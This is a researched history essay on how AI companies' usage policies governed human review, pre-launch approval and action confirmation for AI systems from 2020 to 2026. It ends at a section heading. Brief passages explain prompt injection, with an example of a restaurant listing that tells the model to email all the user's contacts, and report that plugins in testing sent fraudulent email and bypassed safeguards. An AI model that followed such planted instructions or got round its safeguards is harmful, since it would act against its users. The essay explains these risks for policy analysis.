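# How AI usage policies changed what AI systems may do without human approval, 2020–2026

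## Usage policies and the kinds of human oversight they require

A usage policy is an AI company's set of rules for the people who use its models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Cohere each publish one. Most of the rules ban particular content or conduct, such as fraud or weapons design. A smaller number set conditions on uses that the company allows, and some of those conditions determine how much the AI may do before a person has to review its work.

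Between 2020 and 2022, several AI companies wanted to approve an application before it launched, or wanted a person to check the model's text before anyone published it. By 2026 the industry was selling agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. A model's sanctioned autonomy is what a company's rules and products allow it to do without a person approving it first. This autonomy grew over these six years, though unevenly, and a human decision is still compulsory in some areas.

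A provider is a company that offers access to a model. A developer is a person or firm that builds an application on that model, usually through an API, an interface that lets the developer's software send requests to the provider and receive answers.

### How the rules bind, and what else controls the model

Providers often call their usage policies "acceptable use policies." Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 of them and described two ways of giving them legal force. A provider that runs the model on its own servers writes the policy into its terms of service, the contract customers accept when they open an account. A company that releases its model for anyone to download puts the restrictions into a copyright license. The license is weaker because lawyers disagree about whether a trained model can be copyrighted at all, and because the company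 can see little of how people use the model on their own computers.

The contract usually consists of several sets of terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add product-specific rules to a general customer agreement and override it where the two conflict. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are a separate document that every customer must follow or risk losing access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers, firms that use Claude through a cloud reseller, and those firms' customers. A shop that buys an email assistant from a small software company may therefore have to follow the model provider's rules without having read them.

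A usage policy governs what people do. Providers also control the same behavior by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. Klyman calls the rules behind this a model behavior policy. Providers can also limit what the product is able to do. For example, a model with no email tool cannot send email, even if the policy permits it. In a statement that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) distinguished policy-level restrictions on commercial users from safeguards in the model itself. Anthropic likewise tells users that a real-time block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

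Model refusals do little to enforce rules about human review. If a company uses a model to reject job applicants, for example, each rejection letter is harmless text that the model has no reason to refuse to write. The company breaks the rule when it sends the letter before anyone has reviewed the decision.

### Four kinds of human oversight

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds an assistant that answers customer emails for a furniture shop. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the assistant looks up the order and drafts a reply. It can also send the reply and issue a refund. A provider that wants people involved could ask for any of four things.

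An AI provider could require developers to get approval before launching an application, such as an assistant that handles email. The developer describes the assistant to the provider, whose staff approve or reject it. OpenAI used a procedure of this kind, called production review, in its early years. Approval determines whether the assistant may operate and on what conditions, but the provider's staff don't read the individual emails it handles once it is running.

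A usage policy could require a person to review each output. In a shop that uses an AI assistant to answer customer emails, for example, the assistant would draft each reply and an employee would read, correct and send it. The employee can catch a mistake, such as a promise to refund the wrong order, before the customer sees it, but only by actually reading the draft, which they may not be doing by the two-hundredth email of the day.

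When each action needs approval, the assistant does the job itself but pauses before certain steps to ask for confirmation, such as before sending a customer a message and refunding $40. The employee may look closely at the $40 and hardly at the message, and the steps that needed no approval, such as opening the customer's file, have already happened. The amount of oversight also depends a good deal on how long an approval lasts. If the employee clicks "always allow," later actions go ahead without anyone approving them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of agents on the market, covers whether a user approves an action once or approves all later ones too, and whether the user can withdraw the approval.

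Finally, the provider could require only that someone be able to stop the system. The assistant would send replies and refunds on its own while an employee watches a log and can pause it. The first wrong refund would still go out, but the employee could stop the assistant before it sends dozens more.

Reviewing outputs and approving actions both put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review an output, decision or action before it takes effect. The pause button provides only human supervision, in which a person can watch and stop the system but does not approve each step. Companies often use "human oversight" for either, which makes the two easy to confuse. The word "approver" is also ambiguous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.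 As the index summarizes it, an approver in this scheme hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, and so has much less involvement than a person who approves every refund.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. That seems right for the shop. The same model could run under any of the four arrangements, and a better model does not move the shop from one to another unless somebody decides to drop the check.

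Current policies combine the four kinds of oversight. OpenAI must approve national security and law enforcement uses in advance, and it requires human review for high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine. But for its personal agents, OpenAI leaves the user responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences." So the shop could let an OpenAI agent answer complaints about lamps with whatever checking it thought sensible, but could not let the agent turn down job applicants without human review. Anthropic asks for a qualified person to review high-risk advice or decisions before they take effect. For machinery that a model operates without human approval, it asks for a qualified person who can observe the equipment and stop it.

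### Enforcement, and what a provider cannot see

Providers look for violations mainly by monitoring what passes through their servers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models that flag particular kinds of content), reasoning models, blocklists, matching against known files, and user reports. Staff may then review what the software flags. Penalties usually apply to the account. OpenAI can warn the user or limit or end their access, and the user can appeal. Anthropic may also throttle customers, limiting how fast or how much they can use the model.

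All this works well for rules about content, since the phishing email or the malware goes through the provider's systems on its way to the user, but it works badly for rules about human review. When the furniture shop's software asks for a reply to a complaint, the provider receives the complaint and returns a draft. If an employee then reads the draft, that happens inside the shop's software, where the provider can't see it. Routine monitoring can't distinguish a shop that checks every email from one that checks none, because both can send exactly the same requests. The provider could still ask the developer for evidence or investigate after a complaint.

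Intermediaries make it harder for developers to see how their models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on what they disclose. Two that sell mainly to businesses, IBM and Writer, reported that they lack key information about how much their customers use the models and for what. Cloud companies that resell many providers' models would need a separate system to enforce each provider's policy, and in 2024 Klyman saw little evidence that they had built such systems. He still expected most businesses to comply, because their lawyers dislike risk, but expected much less compliance from individual users. This is plausible, but he inferred it from incentives and had no compliance data to test it.

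When a provider runs the agent itself, through a browser or email connection in its own product, it can build the pause for human approval into the software instead of relying on a developer to add one.

### What comparisons of the policies have found

Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies he collected, as they stood in April 2024. Anthropic had 69 of them in its policy, OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6. Klyman points out that these counts are a poor guide to strictness, because all 30 policies also include a general ban on illegal content, which covers many kinds of material.

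He also found that only five of the 30 still had rules against automated posting in 2024, which bears more directly on human oversight. AI21 Labs, an Israeli provider, barred customers from posting the model's text without human intervention anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. Cohere, Databricks and two research collaborations, BigCode and BigScience, also prohibited automated posting.

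By the following year, rules tied to the stakes of a decision were far more common among the large providers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All but DeepSeek had specific requirements for high-stakes uses, and their lists of such uses were similar, covering medicine, law, housing, employment and credit. The two studies used different samples and categories, so they don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with a shift in focus from how text is published to who could be harmed.

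Davidson and colleagues also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026, although their terms treat healthcare with particular caution. Anthropic's launch is less contradictory than it may look, because its rule permits medical uses if a person reviews them, but the rule therefore relies heavily on that review.

Penalties for violating these policies also vary. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the licenses of downloadable models and lists the consequences of a violation as termination for Meta's Llama 4, restricted usage for Google's Gemma, and warnings or removal for Alibaba's Qwen. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, by Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), examines the terms of six consumer chatbot services. All six made users solely responsible for outputs and threatened suspension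 or termination, but none gave clear criteria for which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination.

Companies publish little about how they enforce their usage policies. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 companies, of which 10 disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement and 8 disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. The 2025 index by Wan and colleagues awards five points for usage policies: two for disclosing who may use the model and for what, and three covering the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences. All 13 companies earned the first two points, but only Anthropic earned all five. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, earned at most one of the other three, so none of the seven can have disclosed both how it enforces its policy and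 how often.

### What the historical record consists of

The only sources on how these rules changed are changelogs, archived copies of old policies, and forum posts developers wrote at the time, and each has gaps.

OpenAI's changelog is the longest continuous record, with 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026, but many are a single line. The whole entry for March 9, 2022 is "Refactored into 'App Review'." The entry for January 10, 2024 describes a revision that made the policies clearer and added guidance for specific services. According to press reports that Klyman cites, the same revision deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses. Outside observers can also miss such deletions. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a summary of the revision written for a volunteer monitoring project, describes the older restrictions as rephrased and doesn't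 mention the military.

There is no good figure for how often companies leave changes to their usage policies out of their changelogs, but there is one for safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes and missed 30% entirely. They failed to fully identify 70% of changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu. If usage policies follow a similar pattern, a history based only on changelogs would tend to miss relaxations in particular.

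Archived copies, where they exist, preserve the earlier wording of policies. In a printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 7, 2025, kept by the software company Databricks, the rule on human review applies to "high-stakes decisions." The current text refers to high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions. OpenAI lists this change in its changelog as a clarification. For older versions, researchers mostly rely on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and have to search for these because policies move to new web addresses. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes using site maps to find where OpenAI had previously kept its privacy policy. Systematic monitoring started late. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, a collection that covered 48 AI services, began on September 26, 2023, nearly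 a year after OpenAI had stopped making developers wait for approval.

Forum posts provide some evidence about those earlier years, since developers sometimes reported what OpenAI had told them about their applications. But each post gives only one applicant's side, and developers who were approved quickly had less reason to post.

The largest gap is in permissions that were never public. OpenAI may grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to its restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Klyman notes that custom terms for commercial customers are generally not public either. A published ban is therefore good evidence of the rules ordinary developers faced on a given date, but some customers may still have had permission to do what it prohibited.

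## 2020–2022: Approval before launch and human review before publication

In June 2020 OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API for its GPT-3 family of language models. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it could finish a recipe from the first few lines or write the next reply in a conversation. It had no browser, terminal or email account. It returned text to a developer's software, so a model's autonomy in these years depended mostly on what that software did with the text before a person read it.

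At the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not anticipate every consequence of such a general tool. It began with a private beta for users it selected. It said it was selling access instead of letting people download the models partly because it could cut off harmful applications that ran through its own servers.

### OpenAI's production review

Developers in the beta could experiment, but they needed a further approval, which OpenAI called production review, before releasing an application to the public. According to an OpenAI FAQ updated on September 18, 2020, staff considered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use yet, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the users would be.

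OpenAI gave particular weight to how open-ended an application was. It was worried about tools that allow "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts." A website where anyone can type any instruction and get back pages of prose fits that description, and a spammer can use it as easily as a novelist. The furniture shop's email assistant is much narrower, so a stranger can't easily use it to produce five hundred fake product reviews. This test is mainly about people misusing an application, and has much less to do with whether anyone checks the model's work.

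OpenAI also listed seven constraints that could make an application safer: keeping a human in the loop, restricting who can use it, processing the output before it appears, filtering content, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, actively monitoring use, and limiting topics. Human review was never required for every application, so a developer could presumably win approval without it by restricting the topics and filtering the text.

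Six months later, developers still had to add safeguards before launch, such as rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can make in a given time), user verification or a human in the loop, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by then. One of them, by Fable Studio, used GPT-3 to write lines for Lucy, a virtual reality character, as she talked with visitors. Having a person check each line first would probably have stalled the conversation. The API was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far more than OpenAI's staff could read, so any human check on the text had to come from the developer or the user.

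According to *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a guide for developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people, including the developer's colleagues, saw the model's output. Anyone who went live without approval could lose API access immediately, and perhaps permanently. Staff judged each application separately, but OpenAI's published guidelines gave some idea of how likely approval was. The book's sample application answered questions only from a file of prepared answers, and Tingiris concluded that it fell under OpenAI's label "Almost-always approvable" because its scope was so limited.

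On its application form, OpenAI requested a video of each feature, at most two minutes long, showing the app handling several inputs, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate one. Developers also stated how much text a user could enter, how much the model could return, who the customers would be and what safeguards were in place. The form again listed humans in the loop as one example of a safeguard, along with content filters, monitoring and a notice that an AI had written the text. Tingiris noted that OpenAI also asked for a LinkedIn profile and growth plans. OpenAI promised to approve the application, refuse it or request more information, typically within two business days.

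The reviewers therefore relied on a demonstration and a set of promises. They could see how the software responded to an obscene request but could not confirm that the editor who was supposed to read every draft existed.

### What the 2021 guidelines allowed

Developers were supposed to read OpenAI's use case guidelines before applying. No archived copy of the full 2021 text has turned up, so the account below is a partial reconstruction from OpenAI's changelog, passages that developers quoted on its forum, and staff replies there.

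The first entry in the changelog, for February 26, 2021, reads "Clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators." The word "clarified" suggests that the ban was already in force. Two weeks later OpenAI added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case, and in November 2021 it revised its lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed. Developers therefore faced roughly three tiers, and most of the interesting applications were in the case-by-case tier.

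In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one developer understood the social media rule to cover any text that was ready to copy and paste. Another thought that a tool like Grammarly, which improves sentences the user has already written, would be acceptable. Neither appears from the thread to have worked for OpenAI. If they were right, the rule was stricter than a human review requirement, since OpenAI banned the generator even though a person who copies a tweet into Twitter has had the chance to read it. OpenAI was probably concerned about the volume of short, persuasive text that such a tool could put into circulation, whether or not a person posted it.

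Human review could make tools for longer writing acceptable to OpenAI. A developer pointed out in *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines* that OpenAI encouraged tools for writing articles but listed "writing a significant portion of a video's script" among the uses it would not approve. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said the API was fine for help with scripts if a human was in the loop. The guidelines were apparently not very consistent, and staff resolved at least some of the inconsistencies by requiring human involvement.

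The clearest requirement that a person read every output applied to individuals who posted GPT-3's text under their own names. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an undated text from the GPT-3 period, required them to "manually review each generation before sharing or while streaming," attribute it to themselves or their company, and disclose that AI had produced it. Books written partly with GPT-3 had to explain the model's role in a foreword or similar place, and a human had to take ultimate responsibility for the result. The review requirement was easy to meet, since people normally read a completion before posting it.

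Chatbots were the hardest case. In *Safety guidance*, a forum thread about children and chatbots, OpenAI told the developer of Raven, an open-ended chatbot, that such bots were "a disallowed use case." Another participant then quoted the guidelines, which were slightly less absolute. OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they had extremely strong controls on topics. Bots for general friendship faced the same very high bar, and OpenAI did not allow romantic or sexual ones. A later reply settled on the high bar as the standard, which for a small developer probably amounted to a ban.

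Raven's developer also worried about rate limits, because each chat message triggered at least a dozen requests to the model. Another developer had asked about this on OpenAI's Slack and thought afterward that several requests might be acceptable if they produced a better answer. That developer guessed that OpenAI's real concerns were runaway scripts and a model that generates at length without feedback, when it "can easily wander into unsafe territory." Later agents work by chaining many model calls together with little human input, and none of the surviving passages contains a rule about this.

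A reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes the risks that OpenAI's documentation gave as reasons for restricting chatbots. A chatbot might tell someone with a medical emergency not to seek care, or encourage self-harm, racist beliefs or violence. The list also covers systems connected to machinery, where unexpected output could injure people or damage property. To reduce these risks, OpenAI wanted to limit chatbots to uses with a clear business purpose or some other definite value to the user.

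The developer who started the thread was not satisfied, having learned halfway through building an application that OpenAI might no longer allow it. A developer also objected that a game character can't mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and suspected that OpenAI banned romantic chatbots to avoid bad publicity. Someone else reported testing a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters. When asked whether using a particular slur was racist, the chatbot said no, even when the question was reworded. The developer's objection seems fair for game characters, but the test shows why OpenAI was reluctant to take a developer's word that a general chatbot would be harmless.

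### Cohere and AI21 Labs

Cohere, in Toronto, and AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, sold access to comparable models, but their rules are harder to date. The surviving copy of Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* is undated, but it was probably written before ChatGPT was released. It cites no research later than 2020, and it is presumably older than Cohere's current policy, which has a different structure and was last updated on November 21, 2024. By June 2022, Cohere was also publicly recommending usage guidelines and listing application approval as a way to enforce them.

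In August 2021, AI21 Labs opened its Jurassic-1 model to anyone who signed up, with a cap on how much text they could generate. Developers who wanted to serve production-scale traffic needed a custom model, and AI21 staff reviewed every application for one. The detailed rules appear in a printout of AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* made on August 8, 2024. The printout links to the Jurassic-1 paper, so at least part of the text is probably as old as the launch. By 2024, developers who followed the rules could serve live users "without any additional approval," which suggests that AI21 had dropped its manual review by then.

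| | OpenAI, 2021 | Cohere, undated early text | AI21 Labs, 2021 launch and 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Required above five users | Required for every use | Required for production-scale traffic in 2021; no extra approval in the 2024 copy |
| Social media | No tweet or Instagram generators | No automated posting | No automatic posting to more than 100 people |
| Chatbots | Very high bar for open-ended ones | Must disclose that the text is automated | Allowed in one-to-one chats, with disclosure |
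| Automated decisions | No rule in the surviving passages | Not without a human in the loop | Not where they harm people on the basis of protected characteristics |

AI21's rule for bots depended on how many people would see each message. A bot could post without human review in a team's seven-person Slack channel, and a customer service bot could talk to any number of customers as long as it talked to each one separately. A Twitter bot was allowed only if a person checked each tweet before it went out.

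AI21 restricted open-ended uses with a more mechanical rule than OpenAI's. The developer, not the user, had to supply at least 60 characters of every prompt, or about ten words. This made it slightly harder to resell the raw model to the public through a bare text box. Once an application had more than 100 monthly users, the developer also had to give them a way to report harmful text.

Cohere listed automated posting under "Unsafe unsupervised uses," along with applications that hid the fact that a machine had generated the text. It separately barred developers from using the model's output in larger systems that influence "actions, decisions, or policies without a human in the loop." Of the three companies' early rules, this one is closest to the high-stakes clauses in current policies, because it covers actions and decisions based on the text, whether or not anyone publishes it.

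Cohere's *Generation Benchmarks*, a model card (a document that describes a model's intended uses and known weaknesses), went further. It listed "Human-outside-the-loop" as a form of misuse, which included generating text about people, places or events with no human in the loop. Taken literally, this would have required an employee's approval before the shop's assistant could tell a customer that her lamp had reached Leeds. Cohere can hardly have enforced it that way, since nearly any summary mentions a person, a place or an event. A more persuasive example elsewhere on the card warned against using the model to rank job applicants' CVs, because of known biases.

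### Project December

The best-documented enforcement case from this period concerns a chatbot that OpenAI does not seem to have approved. Jason Rohrer, a game designer in California, built the chat service Project December in the summer of 2020. The San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021) reports that one of his Twitter followers had sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta that he was not supposed to have. For $5, anyone could talk to Samantha, a friendly companion, or create a character from a short description and a sample line. That September, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used some old messages and a paragraph of description to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. Their first conversation lasted ten hours.

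Project December was about as open-ended as a chatbot could be, and it would have had a poor chance in production review. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews in 2021 that it had existed "only by virtue of flying under OpenAI's radar." That remark and the borrowed login make it unlikely that OpenAI allowed the service to go live and later changed its mind, as The Algorithmic Bridge's essay *When AI Can Revive the Dead* states.

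The service ran for roughly a year before OpenAI acted. After the Chronicle's story brought in new users in July 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, which seems to have prompted the company to look at what he was running. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of the Chronicle's story, OpenAI raised concerns that users could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual.

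The Algorithmic Bridge quotes from OpenAI's email to Rohrer. The company acknowledged that some users had found value in the service and offered to help bring it into line with OpenAI's policies. Its conditions were that Rohrer stop users from creating their own characters, filter out sensitive topics, and install a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language.

OpenAI's conditions called for a narrower product with automated checks. None required a person to read Samantha's replies before the user saw them, which would have been unworkable in a live conversation. Rohrer said OpenAI worried that a depressed person might ask the chatbot whether to commit suicide and be told yes, or that an undecided voter might ask whom to vote for and follow the advice. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site, so its reasoning is known only from the quoted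 email and Rohrer's account.

Rohrer found the voting example silly and objected most strongly to the monitoring, which he called a gross violation of privacy. He told The Register that talking to a chatbot was "the most private conversation you can have," because no other person was involved. He said his users were adults and could decide for themselves what to talk about. He also argued that judging whether a conversation is safe requires a thorough understanding of language, and that the only system with that understanding was GPT-3, the model OpenAI considered unsafe.

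The technical argument was partly right. OpenAI had a content filter by then, but had set it to be cautious and accepted more false alarms, so it would probably have interrupted many harmless conversations about grief. That doesn't mean having no filter would have been better, particularly for users in the state OpenAI was worried about. The privacy argument is harder to answer, because software, and sometimes a person, has to look at conversations to find the dangerous ones. Neither Rohrer nor OpenAI could easily solve the separate problem Jessica's sister raised, that someone who grows attached to a simulation may have to grieve again when it disappears.

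Rohrer refused the terms, and on September 1, 2021, he posted what he called Samantha's death sentence. OpenAI began to cut off his access to GPT-3. According to Futurism, Samantha ran on weaker models for a while until Rohrer shut the chatbot down himself. On September 11, he claimed that OpenAI was now searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that used it (Gadgets 360, 2021). A columnist at The Next Web (2021) did not think OpenAI was unimaginative for refusing to support what the columnist considered a snake oil project.

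The case was not an encouraging test of production review. The procedure could stop a developer who filled in the form, but Rohrer had not gone through it, and OpenAI apparently found him only because he became famous and asked for more capacity.

### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

OpenAI had designed its early rules expecting people to use language models for influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway public opinion by deception. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

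OpenAI had also originally capped the length of text that an application could generate. People behind earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI feared that they would use GPT-3 to write them instead. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its policies. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw attention to it, might be the greater risk.

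This appears only in a footnote that doesn't give the number of violations or the length of the pilot, so it is weak evidence by research standards. It is still one of the few cases in which a provider tested one of its own restrictions and publicly reported that it hadn't worked. The pilot also gave OpenAI more reason to be suspicious of tweet generators. But it provides no evidence about human review, because OpenAI described no comparable test of applications with and without a person checking the output.

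OpenAI remained uneasy about removing people from publishing altogether. It cited fully automated copywriting as an example of something that can be good for its users but "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole." It also said it was looking for safety requirements that would reduce risk without "excessive friction" for developers, and production review was an obvious source of friction, with its forms, videos and queue.

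In the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* of June 2, 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs advised other providers to publish usage guidelines and build systems to enforce them. These systems "may include" rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity, so approval was now optional, at least in this advice to others. The companies did not recommend that a person check a model's output before publication, although Cohere and AI21 both had such rules. In a statement published in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, Anthropic, which did not yet sell a model to the public, endorsed the recommendations as an important step.

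### How approval before launch ended

OpenAI phased out its approval system over about a year. On November 18, 2021, it removed the waitlist for GPT-3, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, though they still needed a review before going live (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter for developers. On the same day, it announced a ban on adult content and some other material because its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

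In March 2022 OpenAI recast its guidelines as "App Review," and a simpler form eventually replaced the long pre-launch questionnaire. In June it reorganized the rules by category of application. The main change came on October 25, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for an answer after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. The changelog describes this as part of a move to an "outcomes-based approach" but doesn't explain the phrase. On November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

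Developers had mixed feelings about the October change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer welcomed the faster process and recalled long delays under the old one, although OpenAI's target had been two business days. Another worried about spending months on an application and learning only after launch that they had misread the rules. Under the old system, developers had known before launch whether OpenAI accepted their application. Now they had to interpret the policy themselves and bear the loss if OpenAI disagreed.

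OpenAI gave its fullest explanation a few months later, in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, published on March 1, 2023. The article treats the end of pre-launch review as news, although developers had been discussing the changelog entry since the previous autumn. A spokesperson said OpenAI ended the review because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and because its ability to monitor customers had improved significantly over the past year. Instead of reviewing proposed applications before launch, OpenAI now examined the traffic of live ones and investigated any that looked suspicious.

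The high approval rate could mean that the review was pointless or that developers prepared for it. Developers who read that tweet generators were not allowed had no reason to submit one, and applicants had to describe their safeguards before being approved. OpenAI gave no figures for how many applications it had rejected or had approved only after changes, so there is no way to tell how much the review prevented.

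The argument about monitoring is stronger. Examining traffic shows how customers actually use an application, even as it changes, whereas a two-minute video shows a reviewer only what the developer chose to include. Project December had also shown that a developer could stay outside the approval process for a year. But monitoring finds a harmful application only after it has started operating, and it can't show whether a person has read the output. Production review had at least given OpenAI a chance to ask whether a human would be in the loop.

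There were probably commercial reasons too, though these are inferences by outsiders. TechCrunch pointed out that automation would reduce the work of OpenAI's review staff and let the company accept many more applications. OpenAI was under pressure to make money after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and reportedly expected revenue of $200 million in 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also thinking about competitors. On October 1, 2022, he wrote to the board about a release that OpenAI wanted to make "before Stability or someone else does," in an email that Willison, a programmer and blogger, has quoted from later court proceedings. But the email was not about app review, and it would be a stretch to treat it as evidence of why the review ended. The commercial reasons are compatible with the stated ones, because a company that thinks a check adds little has more reason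 to drop it when it is also holding up sales.

OpenAI resumed reviewing some applications in December 2025, when it opened submissions for apps that run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* describes a review before publication. OpenAI has not brought back the requirement that ordinary applications built on the API wait for approval before launch.

On November 30, 2022, three weeks after the end of registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Winters (2022) described its applications as "nearly endless" in *The Playground is Open*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. ChatGPT was extremely open-ended by the standard OpenAI had applied to developers since 2020. Anyone could type a request on almost any subject and receive several paragraphs that nobody else had read first. A developer proposing the same thing a year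 earlier would have faced the very high bar for general chatbots, and Rohrer had lost his access over a smaller version of it.

OpenAI had more control over ChatGPT than over an outside developer's application. It could see the conversations, train the model to refuse certain requests, and change the product quickly, which was roughly the filtering and monitoring it had demanded from Rohrer. The risks it had named to developers, such as bad medical advice and distressed users, remained. OpenAI did not mention ChatGPT in its reasons for ending app review, and the timing may be a coincidence. But continuing to reject other developers' open-ended chatbots would have been awkward after OpenAI had released its own.

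## 2023 to mid-2024: Models gain tools, and users confirm actions

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could only produce text. If a user asked it to book a restaurant, it could draft an email, but the user had to send it. During 2023 OpenAI connected its models to other companies' services, so a model could reserve a table or send an email before anyone had read its output. The main safeguard OpenAI proposed was to have users confirm such actions first.

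### How a model takes an action

Even a model that books tables only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that "another process" has to follow the instructions in that text. Microsoft likewise told developers that a different system, usually their own software, has to carry out the action.

Suppose a user types "Book a table for two at Rosa's on Friday at 7." The developer has written two functions, small programs that software can run by name. One searches for free tables and the other reserves a table.

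1. The software sends the model the user's message, along with a description of both functions and the details each one needs.
2. The model returns a structured request that names the search function and fills in the restaurant, the date and the number of people.
3. The software runs the search and learns that 7:00 is full but 7:30 is free.
4. The software adds this result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.
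5. The model either writes a question to the user about 7:30 or goes straight to a second request, to reserve the table at 7:30.
6. The software makes the reservation and returns the booking number, and the model tells the user about it.

Willison (2023) recognized this loop as a version of ReAct, an earlier research method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

A confirmation can go between the last two steps. The software holds the request, shows the user "Rosa's, Friday, 7:30, two people," and makes the reservation only if the user clicks yes. The model can't skip this pause because it has no direct connection to the booking service. But the loop also works without the pause, so the developer has to choose to build it.

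The loop also creates a security problem, because whatever the booking service returns becomes part of the model's input. If an attacker adds "email all the user's contacts" to a restaurant's listing, the model may mistake that text for an instruction and follow it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

### Plugins, March 2023

On March 23, 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Twelve companies, including OpenTable, Instacart, Expedia and Zapier, built the first plugins. Users chose which plugins to turn on, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT could then take "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request.

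OpenAI was more cautious with the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, because it was limited to GET requests. Its code interpreter ran programs in a restricted environment with no internet access. Before the launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, and bypass safety restrictions.

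OpenAI seems to have required users to confirm some plugin actions. According to Apidog, which makes software for API developers, OpenAI required plugin developers to build a confirmation step for POST requests, which send data to a service and often change something there, such as adding a booking. *ChatGPT Plugins*, a set of notes on a personal website, lists the same requirement, though both accounts are secondhand.

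OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited developers from using plugins "to automate conversations with real people," according to a participant who quoted the rule in the forum thread *Are Ads Allowed in Plugins?*. OpenAI's changelog, however, has no entry between February 15, 2023, and January 10, 2024. Under the plugin rule, the furniture shop's email assistant could not have answered customers as a plugin. The shop could presumably have built it on the API, since OpenAI's February 2023 policy required only that automated systems disclose that they were AI.

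The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* criticized plugins for giving future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. About a week after OpenAI announced its plugins, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps. The newsletter said OpenAI had probably pressured Anthropic to do this. That is possible, but the timing is weak evidence, since Anthropic may well have begun the work before the announcement.

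### Auto-GPT and similar programs

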